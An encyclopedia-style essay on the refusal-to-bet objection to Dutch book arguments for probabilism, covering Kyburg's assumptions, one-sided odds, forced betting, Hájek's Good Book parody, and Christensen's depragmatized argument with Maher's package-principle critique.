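# The refusal-to-bet objection to Dutch book arguments for probabilism

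## The Dutch book argument and Kyburg's case for refusing the bets

A Dutch book argument is an argument that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. If a person's degrees of belief break those laws, and she buys and sells bets at prices that match them, someone can assemble a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that costs her money whatever happens. The refusal-to-bet objection is that she can turn the bets down. She then loses nothing, so it is unclear what was wrong with her beliefs.

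Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the underlying theory independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death, while de Finetti was publishing by 1930, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against someone who broke the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry, this brevity caused considerable confusion about what he meant to prove. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, made the case for refusing the bets in *Subjective Probability* (1978), where he is unusually explicit about what the argument has to assume.

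### Credences, bets and fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number, normally from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey the probability axioms:

1. Non-negativity: no credence is below 0.
2. Normalization: the credence in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not rain", is 1.
3. Finite additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

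Credences that break any of these axioms are incoherent. (De Finetti applied the word to credences that are open to a Dutch book. By the theorem below, the two uses pick out the same credences.)

An agent is incoherent if she has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The two propositions exclude each other, so the additivity axiom requires her credence in "rain or no rain" to be 1.2, but the normalization axiom requires it to be 1.

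Bets give such numbers a practical meaning. A $1 bet on rain pays its holder $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. On the textbook account, given in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the bet's worth to someone with credence *x* in rain is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by credence, which is *x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0 = $*x*. If the agent is indifferent between buying and selling the bet at that price, it is her fair price. For a bet with stake *S*, the fair price is *qS*, where *q* is the betting quotient, so the price of a $1 bet in dollars equals its quotient.

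Kyburg uses odds, which are equivalent to betting quotients. Someone who bets on a proposition at odds of *a*:*b* risks $*a* to win $*b*, and the corresponding betting quotient is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, someone who pays $0.60 for a $1 bet risks 60 cents to win 40, which is a bet at odds of 3:2.

Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in both the proposition and its negation buys both bets at her fair prices. She pays $1.20. Exactly one bet wins, so she collects $1 and loses $0.20 overall.

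| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 bet on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| $1 bet on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both bets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Neither bet is a trap taken alone, since each can win. Only the pair loses in every case.

### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If a set of betting prices breaks the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.

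The bookie chooses his bets according to how the agent's prices go wrong. The agent above sets her prices too high, so he has her buy. If she had priced each bet at $0.40, he would have her sell. She would take in $0.80 for the two bets, pay out $1 on whichever won, and again lose $0.20. He would also have her sell a bet on a tautology that she priced at $0.90, since she would be certain to pay out $1. For additivity more generally, Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* combines buying with selling. Suppose that in a horse race she prices a bet on Ajax at $0.30, a bet on Bruno at $0.20, and a bet that one or the other wins at $0.60. She buys the combined bet and sells the two separate ones, which leaves her $0.10 down before the race starts. She stays $0.10 down whatever the result. If Ajax or Bruno wins, she collects $1 on the combined bet and pays $1 on the separate one, and if neither wins, no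 more money changes hands.

This theorem would give no reason to be coherent if coherent people faced the same danger. Hájek compares this to the fact that anyone who violates a given principle will eventually die, which is no argument for following the principle because everyone who follows it will die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if a set of betting prices obeys the axioms, no Dutch book consists of bets at those prices. They allowed only finitely many bets, and the meaning of "sure loss" has to fit the axioms. If normalization covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, an agent can satisfy all three axioms and still bet against "nothing is both red and green all over", a bet she cannot win.

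In both theorems, the sure loss occurs only if the parties place and settle the bets. An agent can hold incoherent credences all her life without ever losing money on such bets. The theorems describe which bets a set of prices makes available, and judging the person who holds the credences requires a further argument.

### The argument and the point of refusal

That further argument, in its standard form, has three premises.

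1. An agent's credences match her betting prices: if her credence in a proposition is *x*, her fair price for a $1 bet on it is $*x*.
2. If her betting prices break the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.
3. If there is a Dutch book at her prices, she is open to a sure loss, and it is irrational to be open to a sure loss.

Therefore incoherent credences are irrational.

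The theorem supplies the middle premise, which nobody in this dispute contests. The premise that credences match prices faces a separate objection, unrelated to refusal. Under the usual rule, a bet is fair when its expected net gain is zero. For the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, buying the bet on rain for $0.60 has an expected net gain of 0.6 × $0.40 + 0.6 × −$0.60, or −$0.12, so she should not buy even the first bet at that price. The rule yields the matching price only if her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to Brian Hedden. The refusal objection does not depend on it, and Kyburg can grant that each bet looks acceptable to her on its own.

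The agent can avoid the sure loss by refusing one of the bets. Suppose the bookie sells her the bet on rain for $0.60, so she stands to gain $0.40 or lose $0.60. He then offers her the bet on no rain, also for $0.60. She can now add up her position and see that buying the second bet would lose her $0.20 whatever the weather, so she declines. The bookie never completes the book, and she is left with an ordinary bet on rain.

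If she declines the second bet and it stays dry, she loses $0.60, which is worse than the $0.20 she would have lost by accepting it. But she has avoided a *sure* loss, the only kind that counts against her in the argument. If she sees both offers coming, she can do better by declining both, which leaves her $0.20 better off than accepting both would, whether or not it rains.

Hájek grants the point on the literal reading of the argument: an agent can turn down the bets when she sees them coming, so breaking the axioms may be no practical liability. He adds that she may have no reason to expect a bookie. A person who goes to Venice might die there, but that possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the possible repair of stipulating that agents always take bets they consider fair, because the argument would then rest on a false premise. People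 do turn down such bets, often sensibly.

### The assumptions Kyburg says the argument needs

Kyburg agrees that a rational person will not knowingly accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose, but he argues that she can obey this ban whatever her credences are. In the rain example, she spots the loss by adding two prices and comparing the total with $1. The calculation is the same for someone with credence 0.6 each way, someone with 0.9 each way, and someone with perfectly coherent credences facing a bookie with bad prices. All of them can see that the last bet would complete the book, so they decline it. The ban therefore restricts which sets of bets a rational person accepts, but not which credences she can have. Kyburg (1983) made the same point in *Rational Belief* when he called the demand that credences fit the probability calculus "purely deductive".

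To derive a constraint on credences from the ban, the defender of the argument must rule out the agent's ways of refusing the bets. Kyburg identifies three assumptions that do this, labelled I-A, I-B and I-C.

Under I-A, the agent takes any combination of bets that an opponent selects at her odds. Kyburg's illustration of what happens without it is a person who offers odds of 2:1 on heads and also 2:1 on tails, for the same toss, when only one bet is on offer. She is ready to risk $2 against $1 either way, which corresponds to a betting quotient of 2/3 for each side of the coin and a total of 4/3. If she had to make both bets she would win $1 on one and lose $2 on the other, and be down $1 for certain. With a single bet available she either gains $1 or loses $2, like anyone else who bets. One may well think 2:1 a poor price on a coin. That criticism, though, draws on what one believes about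 coins, and owes nothing to a guaranteed loss. (I-A is close kin to what later writers call the package principle, that a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth singly.)

A person might agree to combinations of bets and still want to choose which side to take. I-B removes that choice by requiring her to be as ready to bet against a proposition as on it at the odds she names. Without I-B, nobody can make a book against the agent who prices both rain bets at $0.40, because her loss came from selling them. If she is only willing to buy, she pays $0.80 and collects $1. De Finetti built the assumption into his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities describes his view as being that someone unwilling to buy a bet at a price must be happy to sell it at that price. This is a strong claim about people who may have no firm opinion.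 It doesn't describe ordinary commerce either, since Gillies observes that stock exchange dealers quote different prices for buying and selling. In a passage Gillies quotes, Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by offering a bet and finding the lowest odds the person will accept. By itself, that procedure tests only one side of the bet.

The simplest escape remains, which is to name no odds at all. Someone ready to honour any odds she posted, in any combination and on either side, could for that reason post none. I-C rules this out by requiring her to post odds. Gillies's account of how to measure a credence has the same structure. Mr B has to choose a number *q* for some event, and then Ms A, a psychologist, sets the stake. She may make it positive or negative, so when he chooses *q* he does not know whether he will be betting for the event or against it.

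When I-A, I-B and I-C all apply, the agent must name a number for every proposition, and the opponent picks the bets, stakes and sides. The ban on sure losses now has an effect, because the agent can no longer satisfy it by declining anything and must instead post numbers that obey the probability axioms. Some versions of the Dutch book argument start from this situation, which is called forced betting.

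### One-sided odds

Kyburg does not conclude that agents may post any odds they like if they are not compelled to bet. He considers agents who post odds and will accept any combination of bets at them, but only on the side they have chosen. He keeps I-A but drops I-B. Each agent states the odds at which she will bet on a proposition and, separately, the odds at which she will bet against it.

His example is again rain. Suppose someone will bet on rain at 3:7 and against rain at 3:7. She will then pay up to $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and up to $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Read as credences, these prices are incoherent because they add up to 0.6 rather than 1. Yet an opponent cannot make a Dutch book against her. If he sells her both bets, he receives $0.60 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains, so she gains $0.40.

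Her odds fix two numbers for rain. The lower one, 0.3, is the most she will pay for a $1 bet on rain. The upper one, 0.7, comes from her bet against rain. If she buys a $1 bet on no rain for $0.30, she loses 30 cents if it rains and gains 70 cents if it does not, exactly as if she had sold a $1 bet on rain for $0.70. Any number from 0.3 to 0.7 is a probability of rain that fits her odds, and her betting gives no reason to single out one of them as her credence.

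One-sided odds give each proposition two numbers, a lower and an upper. The general result is that if the odds allow no sure loss, at least one probability function lies between the two numbers for every proposition. The agent who will pay $0.60 for each of the rain bets fails this condition, because her odds require the probability of rain to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Odds can also fail it when each proposition's pair of numbers is consistent on its own. Suppose someone will pay $0.40 for a $1 bet on each of three candidates, exactly one of whom will win. Some probability fits each bet taken singly, but no probability function gives all three candidates 0.4 or more, and if she buys all three bets she pays $1.20 for a certain $1.

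Cedric Smith had questioned de Finetti's two-sided assumption in 1961, and in 1991 Peter Walley built a full theory of probability on separate buying and selling prices. In the version that Miranda presents in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, the basic requirement is called avoiding sure loss: no combination of bets the agent accepts may leave her worse off in every case. A stricter requirement is that her buying price for a bet be no lower than her other accepted bets already commit her to paying. When her prices meet both requirements, they match the lowest values given by some set of probability functions. The single fair price of the standard argument is the special case where the highest buying price equals the lowest selling price. A Dutch book theorem can therefore be proved without I-B. It needs weaker assumptions about the agent, but its conclusion is also weaker,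 since several different sets of probability functions can yield the same one-sided odds.

Kyburg also had reasons unrelated to betting for representing probabilities as intervals, which on his theory come from known frequencies. In an example from *Rational Belief*, John will go to the movies if he draws a black chip from an urn, and all anyone knows is that between 60 and 70 per cent of the chips are black. The probability that he goes is the interval from 0.6 to 0.7, and the probability that he stays at home is the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. Kyburg holds that for any finite set of sentences, some function that obeys the probability axioms gives each sentence a value within its interval. He therefore accepts something close to probabilism about rational belief, but he denies that the threat of losing bets supports it or that it extends to a single number for each proposition.

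### Kyburg's dilemma

A defender who wants the full conclusion, that each proposition gets exactly one number and all the numbers are coherent, must again assume that the agent is compelled to bet. Kyburg finally asks what odds given under compulsion would measure.

In the forced situation, the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain must post a price for each, and the opponent may buy or sell at those prices. If she posts her credences, he can sell her both bets and make a sure 20 cents. Being rational, she works this out beforehand and posts prices that add up to $1, such as $0.50 and $0.50, or $0.60 and $0.40. Her opinion about the weather doesn't determine which pair she posts, and the exercise has given her no new evidence about the weather. The odds are coherent because she arranged them to be, so an observer who reads them as her credences is misled about what she believes.

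Compelling the agent to bet secures coherent odds but breaks the link between her odds and her beliefs, which was the argument's first premise. Without compulsion, her odds may well express her beliefs, but she can decline a combination of bets, bet on only one side or state no odds, so no sure loss follows from what she believes. Kyburg objects that the standard argument needs both the compulsion and the link to belief, and that no single betting situation provides both.

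Ms A hides the side of the bet so that Mr B's best policy is to quote sincere odds. Gillies explains that Mr B would quote too low if he knew he was going to bet on the event and too high if he knew he was going to bet against it, so because he doesn't know, he has to adjust *q* to his actual belief. This is persuasive for one number, but it doesn't answer Kyburg. Once Mr B has to name numbers for both an event and its negation, he has a second motive, to make them add up to 1, and hiding the side does not remove it.

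De Finetti could reply more directly, because he defined a person's credence as her betting quotient. On that definition, there is no separate belief that compelled odds could misrepresent, so the dilemma does not arise. But the argument then shows only that someone who must bet on everything, on either side and in any combination, should post coherent prices, which Kyburg had never denied.

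## Replies that the agent is forced to bet

The obvious reply to Kyburg is that nobody can really refuse to bet. Some defenders of Dutch book arguments treat every choice as a bet, including the choice to turn down a wager. Others imagine a situation in which the agent cannot refuse, and argue that anything irrational in that situation is irrational in all others.

### Every choice as a bet

Ramsey wrote in "Truth and Probability" that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would decline the bet and stay at home. But staying at home has stakes too, since she misses her trip if the train runs.

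Ordinary life can supply both halves of a Dutch book without a bookie. Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is planning a party. For $60 she can reserve a garden, worth $100 to her if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. For another $60 she can reserve a hall, worth $100 to her if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Given her credences, each reservation is worth its price. If she pays for both, she spends $120 on something worth exactly $100 whether or not it rains. The two owners need not know each other or anything about her beliefs.

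Cases like this weaken the comforting thought that cunning bookies are rare, but they don't show that she has to make both reservations. She can reserve the garden, the hall or neither. She runs some risk whichever she chooses, as Ramsey's traveller does, but she avoids the sure loss.

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that people can always decline real wagers, but proposes treating every decision as a forced choice of exactly one set of wagers from several offered by an imaginary bookie. The bookie charges no commission and pays in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so her need for cash doesn't affect the result. The essay suggests that the further she departs from the laws of probability in handling her beliefs, the more often this bookie will cheat her, but it leaves readers to construct the decision problems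 that would prove this.

Suppose the bookie forces the agent either to buy both of the $1 rain bets for $0.60 each or to hand over $0.10 and buy nothing. If she compares the total outcomes, she hands over the $0.10, whatever her credences, because the bets lose her $0.20 in any weather. She buys the bets only if she values them one at a time, finds each fair, and concludes that the pair has no net cost. To get her to choose the larger loss, the bookie therefore needs both the forced choice and the package principle, which Kyburg's agent rejects.

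Having to choose among acts is also a much weaker condition than having to trade either side of a bet at posted prices. Suppose a homeowner must decide whether to insure her house against fire at the insurer's premium. She has something at stake whether or not she buys, but she can't sell the insurer the same policy at that premium, and nobody asks her to name one. If she buys, an observer learns only that she thinks the policy is worth at least the premium. Most unavoidable choices are like this. Other people or circumstances fix the options, and the chooser doesn't have to post odds, take either side of a bet at those odds, or accept every combination of bets, the three things Kyburg says the standard argument requires.

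A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay suggests asking the agent which side of a bet she would prefer if she had to take one, then varying the price until she is indifferent. This yields a single number even if she would rather take neither side. But preferring one unwelcome option to another does not mean she is willing to accept either, and because the question concerns one bet at a time, her answers don't show how she would treat combinations of bets.

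*Subjective probabilities and betting quotients* (1989) concedes that odds at which someone would be equally willing to bet for or against a proposition are "hardly plausible in practice". Without such odds, the Dutch book argument yields only upper and lower probabilities, as Kyburg found for one-sided odds. The paper still holds that the classic argument is valid in rather idealised circumstances. Defenders who accept this view must specify those circumstances and explain why they matter to people who are not in them.

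### Forced and competitive betting

In *A Modified Dutch Book Argument* (1976), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter start from forced betting, where the agent cannot decline any bet. They argue that incoherence is irrational in that situation and that this verdict extends to all other situations.

Hájek's handbook chapter describes forced betting as a game, simplified from a version by Teddy Seidenfeld. The players are the Agent and the Dutchman, and whatever one wins the other loses. The Agent moves first by assigning a number to each of several states, exactly one of which will occur. The Dutchman sees her numbers and then chooses a stake for each state. A positive stake means that she buys that bet and a negative stake means that she sells it. If her numbers are *q*₁ to *q*ₙ and the stakes are *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, then when state *j* occurs her net result is

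*S*ⱼ − (*q*₁*S*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*S*ₙ).

The Agent's score is the best result she could get in any state, so it is below zero only if she loses in every state. If she posts 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the Dutchman can set both stakes at $1, and her result is $1 − $1.20, or −$0.20, in either weather. With stakes of $1,000, it is −$200. If her numbers obey the axioms, the sum in brackets is a weighted average of the stakes and can't exceed the largest of them, so her score is never below zero. The Dutchman can always hold her to zero by setting every stake at 0, so coherent numbers are her best play.

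The Agent has no option to refuse the bets. If she could decline them after seeing the stakes, she could score zero whatever numbers she had posted. Zero is also the most that coherent numbers can guarantee her, so their advantage would disappear.

In this game, the Dutchman also wants to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate condition from forced betting. It calls the condition competitive betting, which means that each side tries to maximise its own gain. One condition can hold without the other.

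| | The opponent tries to win | The opponent may have other aims |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must bet at her posted odds | Incoherent odds bring a sure loss if he plays well | Incoherent odds may bring a sure loss, a sure gain or neither |
| The agent may refuse | She can decline the bets that would complete a book | She can decline those bets and accept any that favour her |

When the agent must bet, an opponent who doesn't care about winning may choose the sides that give her a sure gain. If she has reason to expect this, she may do better to post incoherent odds. An opponent who wants to win may also fail to make a book, because doing so could depend on a logical truth too complicated for him to recognise. Posting coherent odds is clearly prudent when the agent must bet and the opponent wants her money and knows how to get it. The encyclopedia accepts this, but denies that such a situation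 shows what we should believe outside it.

### From forced odds to beliefs

Extending the conclusion from forced bets to other situations has some appeal, because being made to bet on the weather gives the agent no evidence about the weather. If credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are a mistake when she must bet, it is hard to see how they could be sound when she need not, given the same evidence. But this works only if the forced situation reveals a mistake in her credences, and in that situation she gives a list of odds, which may not match her credences.

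In *The Dutch book argument*, Kennedy and Chihara (1979) describe a case in which a forced agent has good reason to post odds that differ from her credences. She knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she doesn't know which, perhaps because it is a long formula that she has no time to check. She must post odds on the sentence and on its negation. Unless she posts 1 for one of them and 0 for the other, someone who knows which is true can make a Dutch book against her.

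Suppose her credence in the formula is 0.6 and the opponent, who knows whether it is true, may make one $1 bet with her on it. If she posts her real credence, he buys the bet from her when the formula is true, and she loses $0.40. When it is false, he sells her the bet, and she loses $0.60. Her expected loss is 0.6 × $0.40 + 0.4 × $0.60, or $0.48. If she posts 1, she loses nothing when the formula is true and $1 when it is false, for an expected loss of $0.40. So she expects to lose less by posting a certainty she doesn't have. Yet 0.6 may best reflect her evidence, and it would be strange to call her unreasonable for not being certain of a formula she hasn't checked.

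Expectations about the opponent can distort forced odds further. Suppose an agent is sure that it will rain and that the opponent will sell her a bet that pays $1 if it does. Her best price is $0, since she then collects $1 without paying anything. *The insufficiency of the Dutch Book argument* likewise argues that a rational agent might assign a "probability" of zero, in the sense of a betting quotient, to an event she is sure will occur.

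*In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (1985) defends a version close to Jackson and Pargetter's and answers Kennedy and Chihara by requiring that an opponent who chooses the direction of a bet know nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. If neither of them can tell whether the formula is true, he can't reliably put her on the losing side, and she no longer gains by exaggerating. For example, if he shares her credence of 0.6, her best price is $0.60, because any other price would let him choose a side he expects to profit from.

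The restriction also means that the argument no longer supports the whole axiom for agents who make logical mistakes. A credence of 0.6 in a tautology is incoherent even if nobody has recognised it as a tautology. But an opponent who hasn't recognised it cannot ensure that the agent loses, so forcing her to bet gives no reason to condemn her credence. A defender could limit the argument to ideal agents who know every logical truth, as Hájek does when he explains what kind of rationality is at issue. This avoids the problem with the tautology, but it makes the argument less applicable to real people.

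Kyburg's own case still holds under the restriction, because nobody needs private information to see that the two rain prices add up to more than $1. An agent who is forced to bet still has a reason to post odds that do not express her beliefs.

Even if forced odds matched credences perfectly, Jackson and Pargetter would still have to explain why incoherence is irrational for agents who are not forced to bet. An incoherent agent who is forced to bet loses money because someone is there to exploit the incoherence. Hájek borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which a Bayesian Thought Police tortures anyone who violates probability theory. Violating it would then be irrational in some sense, but not in the sense that matters to a probabilist, and nobody would extend the verdict to countries without such a force. In *Coherence*, Skyrms records a similar worry about Jackson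 and Pargetter's argument, asking whether a rational person must always act as if he faces a cunning bettor, even when he doesn't. He thinks this is a problem for the betting story, not for the logic underlying it.

### Hájek's Good Book

The forced agent with prices of $0.60 and $0.60 loses because the opponent sells her both bets. If he buys both from her instead, she takes in $1.20, pays out $1 on the winning bet, and gains $0.20 whatever the weather. Hájek bases a parody of the Dutch book argument on this fact in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005).

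Any Dutch book becomes a Good Book if the two parties swap sides. The agent still considers each bet fair, because her fair price applies to both sides of it, but the set now guarantees her a gain. So if her prices break the axioms, there is a Good Book at those prices. Conversely, if her prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a gain, because swapping sides would turn that set into a Dutch book. Someone could therefore argue that rationality requires incoherence, since incoherent agents have sure gains open to them that coherent agents lack.

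That conclusion is absurd, but the reasoning has the same form as the original and relies on equally secure theorems. Hájek objects that the standard argument is invalid because its premises about sure losses do not establish that incoherence is irrational when equally good premises support the opposite conclusion. This objection would stand even if the agent had to accept every bet she was offered. Hájek's remark that she can turn down all offers comes from a different work, his handbook chapter.

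One could answer the parody by saying that the agent lives in a bad neighbourhood, where people who want to take her money far outnumber people who want to give her money. Hájek replies that coherence would then be a precaution for people in such neighbourhoods, whereas the argument was about what rationality requires of everyone. An agent among generous bookies would have the opposite incentive. The handbook chapter adds that probabilism should not dictate an agent's opinions about the people around her, especially when she has good reason to think that none of them is trying to take her money.

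Hájek repairs the argument by replacing "fair" with "fair or favourable". An agent considers a bet favourable if she can buy it below her fair price or sell it above that price. If she will pay $0.60 for a bet, for example, she will surely also pay $0.50 for it. The replacement changes the coherent agent's position but not that of the incoherent agent, who still has both sure losses and sure gains among the bets she finds acceptable.

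| Bets that count | Agent | Can a set guarantee a loss? | Can a set guarantee a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair only | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair only | Coherent | No | No |
| Fair or favourable | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or favourable | Coherent | No | Yes |

A coherent agent values a $1 bet on a tautology at $1, so she finds it favourable at 80 cents and is certain to gain 20 cents by buying it. The parody required that only incoherent agents could make sure gains, but after the repair coherent agents can make them too. Only incoherent agents are still open to sure losses. Each bet a coherent agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero according to a single probability function, so any finite set of these bets does too, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

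### Whether the repair answers refusal

According to the repaired argument, there is a set of bets, each fair or favourable to the incoherent agent, that together guarantee her a loss. Kyburg can agree, because an agent who would accept each bet by itself need not accept them all. The $0.60 bets on rain and on no rain each pass Hájek's new test, as they passed the old one, but she can still buy the first and decline the second.

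The repair therefore still relies on the package principle. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, a blog post by Schwarz, illustrates the difficulty with the additivity axiom. The standard book against someone who violates the axiom consists of three bets, and if she cares about the net result of all her transactions, it is unclear why she ought to make all three. She would have to be myopic, considering each trade on its own.

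People can have ordinary reasons for valuing a set of bets differently from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might gladly risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both, because he could end up walking home. In an example of Hájek's, placing one bet changes the prospects of another. A man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he should be less confident about her mood.

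A defender might apply the argument only to bets that don't interfere with each other. Hájek points out that the Dutch book theorem would then fail, since an agent might violate the axioms only on propositions where the bets do interfere. Paying the bets in utility solves the bus fare problem, but as the encyclopedia observes, it assumes that utilities are additive, and an agent committed to a sure loss in utility is still not obviously irrational.

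Neither kind of interference is present in the rain example, however, if the agent values only money and values each dollar equally. Suppose she already holds the bet on rain. Buying the bet on no rain for $0.60 would leave her $0.60 worse off than declining it if it rains, and $0.40 better off if it doesn't. The bet would have made the same difference in each case when she considered it alone and found it fair. She now declines it because she has added up the total. That protects her from the sure loss, but she has judged the same prospect acceptable in one case and unacceptable in the other, though the only difference she cares about between them is the total she would end up with.

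## Replies that the fault lies in the beliefs

An agent who finds the bet on no rain fair by itself, but unacceptable once she holds the bet on rain, may never lose money. Even so, the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt think that the way she values her options is flawed and that a Dutch book merely dramatises the flaw.

### One option, two values

They take the idea from Ramsey, who thought it absurd that someone's "choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". In the horse race, the separate bets on Ajax and Bruno together pay $1 if either horse wins and nothing otherwise, just as the combined bet does. If the agent values the pair at the sum of its prices, she values the same prospect at $0.50 under one description and $0.60 under another. The bookie buys it from her at the low price and sells it to her at the high one.

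Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time. Violations of normalization can show this inconsistency with only one bet. Someone with credence 0.9 in a tautology values at $0.90 a bet that pays $1 if the tautology is true, but she values a gift of $1 at $1, even though both are certain to give her $1.

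An agent with inconsistent evaluations still has them if she declines every bet. Armendt says that objections of this kind apply to the betting story but not to the situation it illustrates. He allows that someone might have good reason to accept a rich reward for being inconsistent, but he thinks the inconsistency would still be a flaw.

Some violations of the axioms don't involve two evaluations of one option. Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch book arguments, gives the example of someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because she doesn't know that it has been proved. On some accounts of propositions, she has made only one judgement about one proposition.

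Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, instead proposes a test modelled on logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Mahtani likewise counts agents as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every such interpretation. For example, if Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are, he would pay £1.10 for two bets that together return £1, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean.

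Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, but she is only 80 per cent sure that this is her credence. So she would accept £0.80 to sell a bet that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and a bookie who knows her credences can be certain that she will lose. But she would win on another interpretation of the word "credence", so her imperfect self-knowledge doesn't make her fail the test.

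### Beliefs without preferences

Skyrms describes the laws of probability as "pragmatic consistency conditions" on how people evaluate bets. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), David Christensen objects that this misplaces the fault. Suppose someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. On the pragmatic reading, her mistake is fundamentally an inconsistency among her preferences. That could be true only if having certain preferences were part of having those beliefs, as de Finetti held when he defined credences in terms of betting.

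One might defend the connection between belief and betting by saying that a belief is partly constituted by its typical effects. A strong belief that it will rain usually brings a willingness to pay for bets on rain, and also a strong belief that it will rain or snow. But probabilism is interesting only if people can believe strongly that it will rain without believing strongly enough that it will rain or snow. If the link between those two beliefs can fail, Christensen sees no reason why the link to betting can't fail too.

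Christensen then imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If they thought rain was more likely than rain or snow, they would surely be making a mistake, but the mistake couldn't be an inconsistency in their preferences, since they have none. Christensen finds it strained to explain what is wrong with them now by saying that their beliefs would produce inconsistent preferences if they ever came to want anything. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) makes such agents easier to imagine by describing a person who gradually cares less and less about more and more things. Even if he came to care about nothing, it doesn't seem that he would lose his beliefs.

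Armendt doesn't define beliefs by bets either, but he limits his argument to beliefs that guide action, so it doesn't apply to creatures who never choose anything. Christensen rejects a similar restriction in Ramsey. The same degree of belief that makes someone bet that there is an intruder in the house also makes him afraid, so a fault in that belief should be a fault whether or not he has any choices to make.

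### The depragmatized argument

In his 1996 paper, Christensen keeps the Dutch book theorem but replaces the claim that agents will bet at their credences with a claim about what their credences justify. His argument, restated here in terms of prices instead of odds, has three premises besides the theorem.

1. A credence sanctions as fair a bet at the matching price. In other words, it justifies, other things being equal, the judgement that the bet is fair.
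2. If someone can work out a priori how to use a set of prices to inflict a sure loss, those prices are defective.
3. If an agent's beliefs sanction each price in a defective set, her beliefs are defective.

Incoherent credences are defective because, by the Dutch book theorem, they sanction a defective set of prices. The defect resembles a contradiction because it can be identified a priori. A bookie can exploit an agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain without knowing anything about the weather, so the agent's problem is not that her beliefs fit the weather badly.

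Refusing to bet doesn't affect any of these premises. The agent may hate gambling or foresee the sure loss, but her credences still justify a price of $0.60 for each bet. Kyburg's dilemma doesn't arise either, because nobody has to make her post odds and then treat them as evidence of what she believes. It also doesn't matter that she might meet a generous bookie. A fair price favours neither side, so prices that guarantee her a gain are as unfair as those that guarantee her a loss.

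The argument, however, assumes that agents have exactly one credence in each proposition. If someone's opinion about rain is better described by Kyburg's interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the argument gives them no reason to settle on a single number.

The first premise may also seem circular, because the matching price comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes coherent credences. Christensen replies that people who know nothing of the laws of probability can still see that a credence of 2/3 makes 2:1 odds fair. He offers the argument as intuitive support for probabilism, not as a conclusive proof.

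### Maher and the package principle

Patrick Maher, a philosopher who preferred to defend probabilism using axioms about rational preference, criticised this argument in 1997. As Christensen reports, Maher held that the argument cannot establish additivity without the further premise that if an agent's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction the two together as fair.

The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 shows why somemight deny this. Her credences sanction each $0.60 bet, but she knows that the pair loses money, and it is hard to see how her beliefs justify calling the pair fair. Maher's opponents cannot reply that her credences should have added up to 1, because that is what they are trying to prove.

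The missing premise is the package principle, restated as a claim about what beliefs justify. Maher found that the depragmatized argument also needs this premise, even though nobody in that argument places a bet.

Armendt is candid that his own reading has the same gap. For the horse race, additivity requires two equalities:

value of Ajax bet + value of Bruno bet = value of the pair = value of the combined bet.

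Consistency requires an agent to value the pair of bets and the combined bet equally, since they are the same prospect. Under the package principle, the value of the pair must also equal the sum of the values of the separate bets. An agent who rejects this principle can value the separate bets at $0.30 and $0.20 when she considers them singly, and the pair and the combined bet at $0.60 each, without giving any option two different values.

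People do sometimes value two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values. In Armendt's version of the bus-fare case, a man has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but he would rather take a $6 cab. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, or make the same bet on a five, but he won't make both because he could lose his bus fare.

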